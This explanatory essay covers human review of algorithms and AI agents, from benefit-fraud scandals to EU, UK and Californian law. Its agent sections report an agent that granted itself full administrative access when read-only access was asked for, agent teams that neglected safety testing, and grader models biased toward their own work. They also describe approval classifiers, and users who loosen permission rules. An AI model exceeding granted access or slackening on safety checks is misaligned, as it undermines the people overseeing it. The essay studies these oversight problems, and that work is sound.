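Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud decisions in Michigan. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state's automated system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and those affected waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement.

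The Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to select childcare benefit applications for manual checks. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials had to check applications with high risk scores but received no information about why the scores were high. The model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, which the country's data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory.

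The model was only part of the scandal. The tax authority also demanded full repayment from parents who had made small paperwork mistakes, and for years the courts accepted its strict reading of the law. A reviewer who found that a parent had left out a document might therefore have followed the rules, confirmed the decision and caused great harm. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

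### What the successful reviewers knew

The reviewers who improved on a system had relevant evidence that did not depend on its output. In Allegheny County, they had the telephone call and the correct entries in the county's records. The radiologists had the scan, so they could look for clots the AI had not marked. The better bail judges used facts about a defendant's health and finances that the algorithm did not consider.

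Staff in Michigan often relied on the same averaged wages as the computer. Dutch officials could read a family's application, but they did not know why the model had flagged it. Even if they found a missing signature, they could not tell whether the model had flagged the family for a bad reason.

Extra information alone is not enough, however. The weaker bail judges also had facts that the algorithm lacked, but using them made their decisions worse. For example, they gave too much weight to an address in another state, which does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave. The two groups of judges seem to differ in which facts they considered relevant, though part of the evidence for this is their own survey answers.

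Feedback may help reviewers learn which facts matter. A radiologist sometimes finds out from a second scan or a colleague whether a diagnosis was right. A bail judge finds out only about mistaken releases, not mistaken detentions. This one-sided feedback could teach judges to be more cautious without making them better at judging risk.

### What an override rate can show

Organisations often know how many outputs their reviewers change, but not how many of those changes are right. The override rate combines correct and wrong changes:

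Override rate = eh + (1 − e)f

As before, e is the system's error rate, h is the catch rate and f is the wrong-override rate. Many combinations of the three produce the same result. In each invented example below, a reviewer changes 200 of 10,000 outputs.

| Situation | Wrong outputs before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewer | 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 |
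| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 180 | 20 | 840 |
| Accurate system, random overrides | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 2%, and in each of the first two rows, 90% of the overrides are correct. The Northwell figures resemble both rows, and only a check of the scans on which the radiologists and the AI agreed could show which row describes Northwell better.

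Wagner's criterion of authority requires reviewers to change decisions regularly, and treats very rare disagreement as a sign of quasi-automation. This is reasonable for a system that often makes mistakes. But in the earlier example, where the system errs in only 1% of cases, the ideal reviewer would change only about 0.15% of its outputs. Demanding more overrides from that reviewer would probably lead to more errors.

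A high override rate is no better evidence of careful review than a low one. The city's bail judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, yet most of the judges did worse than the algorithm. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the tool less often after seeing its recommendations, but the judge's decisions were no more accurate.

People can also agree with an AI at the same rate in different ways. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts to see more information. Radiologists who did this for 8% of alerts agreed with about 81% of the AI's flags, as did those who did it for 45%. Those who did it for 26% agreed with 91%. The radiologists who looked at the fewest alerts may have ignored the AI, while those who looked at the most may have examined its findings closely.

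The direction of the overrides also matters. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) sorted people under arrest into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Custody officers used it to help decide who could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. The developers designed the tool to overestimate risk more often than it underestimated it, because they considered missing a dangerous offender the worse mistake. Officers who changed many "high" ratings and few "low" ones might have been responding sensibly to this design, or they might have been lenient towards people they liked. Counting the changes would not show which explanation was correct.

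Even a reviewer who may change only a limited number of recommendations can significantly alter a system's overall results, as Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) show in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*. Suppose that an employment office has 100 training places for 1,000 jobseekers, and an algorithm recommends 50 women and 50 men. A reviewer who replaces ten of the women with ten men changes only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations, or 2%, but reduces the number of places for women from 50 to 40.

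To find out how well its reviewers work, an organisation has to check a random sample of the outputs they accepted as well as those they changed. These checks should be blind and use evidence that was not in the original file. If Michigan had asked a second employee to check the accusations against the same averaged wages, the two would have agreed on most of the false ones.

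## Approving the actions of AI agents

A radiologist who checks an AI tool considers one output about one scan, whereas an AI agent produces a long series of outputs and acts on most of them. The AI developer Anthropic defines an agent as a model that directs its own work. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats this until it finishes or needs to check with a person. Suppose a benefits agency gives an agent a new claim. The agent reads the form, finds two wage records that disagree, picks one, updates the file, calculates the payment and drafts a letter. Its choice of wage record may have determined the decision that the letter announces.

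### How the three stages change

An agent's behaviour depends on its written instructions, the documents it retrieves, what it has stored from earlier tasks, and the systems it can open or change, as well as on training data and case records. People now control all of these at the data stage. An outdated guidance page can mislead the agent on every claim, much as bad training data would, but staff can replace the page in minutes. Memory is harder to correct, because an agent that has stored a summary of the old rule may keep using it after the page is replaced.

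Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's authority into four parts: the data it may read, what it may infer, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control covers only the first, and they call control over the other three "action control". For example, an agent may need to read a claimant's bank details but not to change them.

At the evaluation stage, people can examine the log of the agent's steps as well as the result. For example, an agent may write a correct letter but open a stranger's file in the process, which the letter may not show. Logs are long, so organisations often use another model to grade them.

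With an AI agent, the final decision becomes a series of requests for approval, each for a single action. An official could approve 40 of them in a row without considering whether the agency should refuse the claim.

### Ten thousand actions a day

If an agency's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 20 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take about 56 hours a day, which is full-time work for seven people.

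An organization could ask people to approve only an AI agent's irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), these made up only 0.8% of almost a million actions by agents using the company's models.

| What people approve | Actions a day | Time for each | Total time | Actions that go ahead unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
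| Everything | 10,000 | 20 seconds | 56 hours | 0 |
| Irreversible actions | 80 | 20 seconds | 27 minutes | 9,920 |
| Irreversible actions, with more care | 80 | 5 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 9,920 |

In the last row, one person has time to open the file and check the agent's work. But the 0.8% is a model's estimate, and nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. A benefits agency sends letters and makes payments, which are harder to undo. If 5% of its agents' actions were irreversible, checking each one for five minutes would take 42 hours.

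The 9,920 unseen actions are reversible, but somebody has to notice a mistake before reversing it. If 1% of these actions are wrong, the agents make about 99 unseen mistakes a day, some of which will affect the actions that people do approve. A reviewer who sees only the letter will find that it matches the file, because the agent wrongly changed the file 20 steps earlier. To catch that mistake, the reviewer needs the original wage records and a list of the agent's changes.

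An agency may also want approval for reversible actions that would be expensive to get wrong. If a reviewer costs $36 an hour, a 20-second check costs 20 cents. If 1% of actions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, one check in 200 prevents an error, so checking pays for itself when an error costs more than $40. If the reviewer catches only 5% of the errors, an error has to cost more than $400. Inattentive approval is therefore worth its price only for the most serious actions. This calculation does not include the cost of correct actions that reviewers block.

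### What users do with the requests

The best figures come from programming, where agents spread first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Those approvals could be correct, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. A plan is closer to what users care about, and they may reject it simply because they want something else.

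Many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's earlier study found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between two messages from the user.)

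Anthropic interprets this as users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but a user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, so the interruption rate would rise anyway as people stopped approving each one. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow or did too much. The figures do not show what share of the agent's errors users caught. People also seem to be less involved in complex tasks. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic considers these estimates upper limits.

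People can also review an agent's finished work and send it back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

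The reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments in their latest reviews than in their earliest. The researchers take this as a sign of habituation, meaning that people look less carefully after many good experiences. However, reviewers also comment less when they find fewer faults. Developers updated the agents during the period, and the study did not measure code quality directly, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more.

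### Letting a model approve

Anthropic tested reviewers' attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told what it was measuring. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

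A classifier, a model that checks each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Requiring the testers' approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share blocked only to just under 90%.

The test probably understates what people can do. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The commands were also recognisably dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch, whereas a professional may know that an ordinary-looking payment is going to the wrong person. Anthropic gives the classifier's catch rate but not the share of safe commands it blocked. A wrong block matters less here than in a benefits decision, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

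Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is limited because the samples were not random, users may choose manual approval for different kinds of work, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

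In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and small-team customers. OpenAI also normally runs its coding agent, Codex, with automatic review. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes this as handing final approval to a separate reviewer agent, while people increasingly judge the work by evidence such as passed tests and screenshots. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

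Anthropic also argues against laws requiring a person to approve every action, because such laws would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The results with the testers support this argument, although Anthropic sells agents and benefits from the conclusion. It proposes instead that people should be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. An inspector would find it harder to check whether people can do this than to check a record of approvals.

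### Limits set in advance

An organisation can also decide beforehand what an agent may never do. A benefits agency could let its agent draft refusals but not send them, cap the payments it can make, and stop it after 50 changes to files in an hour. The last rule guards against small mistakes that add up. Such limits apply to every later action, whether or not anyone is paying attention at the time.

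Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secret data to an outside address, and organisations can add others. But users can also weaken the protections. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything.

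Fixed limits also cannot cover every situation. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. A rule against granting access would have prevented this but also blocked the legitimate request. The classifier compared the role with the user's request, so it stopped the action.

### Models that grade models

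A model that grades an agent's work can read every log, which no group of people could do at 10,000 actions a day. Agents' work also contains many faults for a grader to find. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

However, the grader's own errors may be systematic. For example, a grader that is the same model as the agent may favour the agent's work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the models' bias towards their own work and sometimes increased it.

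A modest bias in the grader can reverse a comparison. Suppose an agent and an employee each answer the same 100 letters, and the employee's answer is better for 60 of them. If the grader wrongly prefers the agent's answer for 20 of those 60 and makes no other mistakes, the agent appears to win by 60 to 40. An agency could detect this by having people grade a random sample without knowing who wrote each answer. A grader from another developer might also help, but it could share other faults with the agent. Checking facts, such as whether the wage in the file matches the payslip, is safer where possible.

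### Teams of agents

Organisations increasingly divide work among several agents, which may each do their part well without any of them checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

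The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated only 27 patients, all of whom had sepsis, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

In each team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An organisation therefore cannot predict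 how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix it when they found that it missed patients. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams' programs did. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

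This explanation is reasonable but not conclusive. The model that identified these behaviours in the logs had access to each program's final result, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. The explanation also fitted the news recommender less well, and all the models came from Anthropic.

The researchers also tested remedies. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file, increased the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points. The specification alone produced a gain of 15 points, apparently by making each agent more cautious in its own part of the program. A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having agents approve one another's work, even with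 instructions to consider safety.

A person who approved each agent's part separately would have the same narrow view as the reviewing agents, so an organisation has good reason to make somebody responsible for testing the assembled result. The experiment did not include a human safety lead, who would have the authority but would need far more time to read eight agents' code.

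## What the law requires at each stage

An organisation that uses algorithms or AI agents to make decisions about people has legal duties at all three stages. In the European Union, most of these duties come from two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers organisations that handle personal data and gives rights to the people the data is about. The AI Act of 2024 is more like product safety law. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that assess people for welfare benefits, credit, jobs or school places, as well as many medical devices. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system, from the *deployer*, who uses it.

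The European Commission's online edition of the amended Act includes Article 10 on data, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 26 on the duties of deployers and Article 72 on monitoring after sale.

| Stage | AI Act: provider | AI Act: deployer | GDPR: organisation using the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Use suitable data and look for bias (Article 10) | Use relevant, representative input data where it controls them (Article 26) | Keep data accurate, give people access and correct errors (Articles 5, 15 and 16) |
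| Evaluation | Monitor the system after sale (Article 72) | Monitor it in use, keep logs and suspend it if it poses a risk (Article 26) | Assess the impact of risky processing beforehand (Article 35) |
| Final decision | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assign competent people with authority (Article 26) | Take no significant decision solely by automated means, with exceptions (Article 22) |

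The AI Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act. The GDPR applies to personal data in any computer system, however simple.

### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start most of them in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as welfare, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

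The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The law presumes that a provider who follows an official standard complies with the corresponding duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Until they finish, providers must decide for themselves what counts as "sufficiently representative" data under the Act.

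Systems already on the market before the duties apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private companies have no such deadline. An employer could therefore use a hiring tool released in early 2027 for many years without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid redesigning a system, even if an evaluation shows that it needs a redesign.

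### Duties over data

Article 10 covers several of the faults described earlier. Providers have to consider their design choices, where the data came from, how people labelled them, and what they are supposed to measure. The developer of the American health algorithm would have had to address its assumption that medical costs measure need. Providers must also look for bias, especially where a system's outputs can influence its later inputs. The data must be as complete and free of errors as possible, but the Act sets no numerical limits.

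Looking for bias often requires sensitive data. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the racial disparity only because they knew the patients' race, and the GDPR restricts the use of such information. A new Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use it to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but did not require those newly covered to look for bias.

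Deployers are responsible for input data only to the extent that they control it. A hospital, for example, controls the patient records it enters into a scoring tool.

The GDPR lets individuals obtain a copy of their data and have errors corrected. Article 16 also lets them complete an incomplete record. The woman in the invented Robodebt example had no error to correct, because her annual income was recorded accurately, but under EU law she could have asked the agency to add the dates of her job. This could have removed her false debt, though the agency could have gone on averaging everyone else's income.

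### Duties to monitor a system

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The EU did not formally postpone this article, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so it has little practical effect before then.

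Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for monitoring. If a deployer has reason to think a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months can be too short for a proper evaluation, because an agency may delete the earliest logs before it has analysed how those cases turned out.

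Deployers will also have to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the text of a related right to an explanation of the system's role in a significant decision. The notice and the explanation could help people appeal, but neither requires the deployer to look for other cases with the same fault.

### Human oversight and the right to avoid automated decisions

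Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its outputs, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendments did not change this requirement. They did weaken a more general duty to train staff in AI, which no longer requires any particular level of knowledge.

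The AI Act does not generally require a person to decide every case. However, for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them catches 60% of wrong matches and wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, 16% of wrong matches get through, compared with 40% for one checker, but they reject about 4% of correct matches instead of 2%. Two people who look at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake, though. National or EU lawmakers can waive the second check for police, migration and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

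The GDPR gives the final decision more legal weight than the earlier stages. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. It must then provide safeguards, which for decisions based on a contract or consent include letting the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

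If a person is genuinely involved in the decision, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR does. This gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer whether or not the reviewer improves anything. If a lender received 100,000 applications a year, an employee could spend 20 seconds on each in about 556 hours, which is less than four months of full-time work. That may be much cheaper than redesigning the system or handling thousands of challenges.

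Europe's data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a computer's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

### The SCHUFA judgment

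In case C-634/21, a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from the German company SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for information about her data and how it calculated the score. The company told her the score and the general method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions. There had to be a decision, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and it had to have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically. On its effect, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused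 a consumer loan if the probability was too low.

The Court concluded that the score itself is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores because it did not grant loans, and the bank usually could not because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated them. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person has not objected. It left the German court to decide whether a national law authorised the scoring, but expressed serious doubts about that law.

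The judgment makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by placing a person at the end of the process, but the Court did not define "strongly". Suppose a bank refuses 98% of applicants whose score is below a certain level. Its employees may follow the score without thinking, or they may examine every file and usually agree with the score. A court could not tell which from the percentage alone, just as it could not from an override rate. It would have to ask what the employees looked at, how long they took and whether they could have reached a different decision.

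The Court built on the ruling in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but the organisation could, for example, explain how different data would have changed the result. If it claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh the competing interests.

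Government agencies face a similar question when software selects people for checks. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) urged the tax administration to plan a review of its automated selection tools, including whether they comply with Article 22. The request was part of a project on preventing discrimination there. If selection alone seriously affects someone, careful review by an official later in the process may not be enough to comply with the law.

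The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 in a separate package of amendments. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states removed the change from a draft compromise, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The law firm Garrigues described the wider package as still awaiting final approval as of July 2026.

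### Tests for meaningful involvement

#### The Netherlands

Few court decisions address how much a person must do when intervening in an algorithmic decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) therefore also draws on guidelines, research and the experience of the authority's staff. The authority published the final document in July 2025, after a public consultation described in its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

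The document has four parts. The part on people covers the reviewers' competence, their authority to depart from the output and their ability to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, as Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* also notes. The part on technology and design covers how a system presents its results, since a screen can steer people towards agreement. The part on process covers, for example, when the reviewer sees the case and how much time they have. The part on governance requires the organisation to make someone responsible for the arrangement and check that it works.

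These criteria resemble Wagner's list for recognising quasi-automation, but they help organisations comply with an existing legal duty. Applying them requires a good deal of judgment. Twelve seconds is almost certainly too short for a loan application, but the authority could hardly set one minimum time for both loans and parking permits.

#### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, organisations have to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

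Under the new rules, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically, but they must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, calls this "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

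The change reduces the incentive to add a token reviewer, because it makes full automation lawful in more cases. It also puts more of the work on the person affected, who has to ask for human intervention after the decision. If British claimants do so as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients appeal, many errors will remain uncorrected.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance on the new articles and was published for consultation in March. According to the law firm Wiggin, it proposes a broad meaning of "decision" that includes a conclusion or outcome. On that reading, the Department for Work and Pensions may already make a decision when its model refers a request for an advance to an official. That leaves open whether the short delay that follows is significant enough, though it could be for someone with no money for food.

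Organisations still differ in how they put meaningful human involvement into practice, according to evidence the ICO (2026) cites in a draft impact assessment of the guidance.

#### California

California's privacy regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 and give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. These rules cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. Businesses must notify people before using technology to make these decisions, explain how it works on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

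The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to National Law Review, a person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision on that basis, so merely clicking "approve" is not enough. If a manager meets all three conditions, the rules do not apply to the technology at all, according to the employment law firm Littler.

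An earlier draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer treated as the main reason to reject someone. This was close to the SCHUFA test. Under the final version, an employer can give a hiring score great weight and still avoid the rules if the manager genuinely considers the other information. The CPPA also rejected a request to refer specifically to AI in the definition, in *FSOR Appendix B*. The rules already cover any technology that replaces human decisions, including simple programs that the EU's AI Act would leave out.

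| Regime | What makes human involvement count | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR) | Real influence on the result, with authority, competence and consideration of relevant data | Article 22 does not apply |
| UK | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision, judged partly by the role of profiling | The special safeguards for automated decisions do not apply |
| California | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of all relevant information and authority to change the decision | The technology falls outside the rules on automated decisions |

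### Can oversight become an empty procedure?

The legal scholar Riikka Koulu warned in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (2020) that human oversight could become an "empty procedural shell". Oversight attracts lawmakers because it is easy to introduce and inspectors can check that it exists. An organisation can then use the presence of a person to justify automation, even if that person does little to protect anyone's rights. Koulu also points out that it is unclear what the human is supposed to add. The law has traditionally controlled officials' discretion through procedures such as giving reasons and allowing appeals, and lawmakers cannot assume that an official working with a computer will use discretion well.

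Lazcoz and de Hert worry that organisations may hand their responsibilities over to machines. They consider human intervention necessary, but think it must be part of a system in which the organisation can account for its decisions. They doubt that a right to request human intervention achieves this, so they turn to the GDPR's general accountability rules, which require an organisation to be able to show that it complies. For example, an impact assessment could set out in advance who will intervene and what information and power they will have.

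Courts can examine whether a human reviewer's involvement was meaningful. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to remove drivers from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but did not show what qualifications or knowledge they had. The court concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. The SCHUFA judgment closed off another way of avoiding that article. A deployer that gives its reviewers no authority will also breach the AI Act once the duties for high-risk systems begin.

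The legal tests deal well with reviewers who do nothing, but less well with those who work hard and make decisions worse. Participants in the Zurich experiment, for example, had the authority to adjust a model's estimates but made them less accurate on average. With suitable training and enough information, they could have met all three Californian conditions. None of the legal tests sets a minimum rate for catching errors or a maximum rate for wrongly overriding the model.

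There is a reasonable argument for leaving such figures out. The right answer is often unknown or a matter of legitimate discretion, and people may have a claim to be heard by someone who can understand their circumstances, even if this does not make decisions more accurate on average. But where an organisation justifies human review as a protection against errors, a regulator could ask for evidence from blind checks of a random sample. The GDPR's accountability principle would give the regulator a basis for asking, although the law does not prescribe this method.

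### The weakest stage under each regime

The AI Act has detailed rules on data and requires monitoring, but it is weak on evaluating the decisions that people and systems make together. A provider may know how accurate its model was before sale, but only the deployer knows what its staff did with the outputs. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system, but does not explicitly require the deployer to compare final decisions with correct answers or to check people whom the system never selected. Selective labels could therefore remain a problem even if the provider and the deployer both followed their instructions.

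The GDPR is also weakest at the evaluation stage. Its rights of access, correction and challenge mostly concern one person's data or decision, so someone who obtains their own record still cannot see whether the system treats similar people the same way. An impact assessment can address systematic errors, and organisations must review it when the risk changes, but Article 35 does not require them to compare outcomes between groups regularly.

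In the UK, data protection law imposes duties on data and evaluation that remain close to those of the GDPR, but without the AI Act's more detailed requirements. Protection at the final-decision stage is now weaker than in the EU because the law often requires a person to step in only after the decision and on request. The new safeguards could still work well if organisations make them easy to use and also trace successful challenges to their causes.

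California's rules on automated decisions are weakest at the data stage, because they have no equivalent of the AI Act's standards for training data. They also do not require businesses to publish comparisons between groups, which New York City requires for hiring tools. The rules come from a consumer privacy law that applies to businesses, so they do not cover government agencies. A Californian who loses a public benefit because of a faulty algorithm has to rely on other law.

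## Where to place human effort: the competing proposals

The law imposes duties at all three stages but largely leaves organisations to decide how to divide their staff's time among them. An agency with ten people to spare could have them all check decisions before they take effect, or have some of them test the system and repair its data. Writers on oversight disagree about this choice, partly because they differ on what reviewers can do and what they want from them.

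### Stepping in before the harm occurs

The EDPS favours real-time oversight because it can prevent harm, whereas remedies may come too late. A family that loses its home after a wrongful benefit refusal does not get it back when the agency pays the arrears. The EDPS also objects to checking only a sample of decisions, since this usually happens after the event and may miss errors in the unchecked cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that developers cannot list everything an AI agent might do, so testing before release cannot replace supervision while the agent works.

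A reviewer who could prevent harm may still fail to notice it, as happened in many of the experiments. The EDPS accepts this and gives an example from Poland, where job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Harm can also occur before the review. If police arrest someone because a system wrongly picked them out, an officer who later releases them prevents only part of the harm.

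The EDPS therefore does not think review can make up for a system's defects, and it also wants public evaluation and approval before deployment. Its claim about when a person can prevent the most harm does not imply that most staff should work at that point.

### Making agencies justify the algorithm

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, which most research suggests they cannot do reliably.

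If that is right, requiring oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to the person who uses it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, but had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the investigators, because they chose to use such a system.

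Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. They would first have to show that it suits the decision, given how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
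| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |

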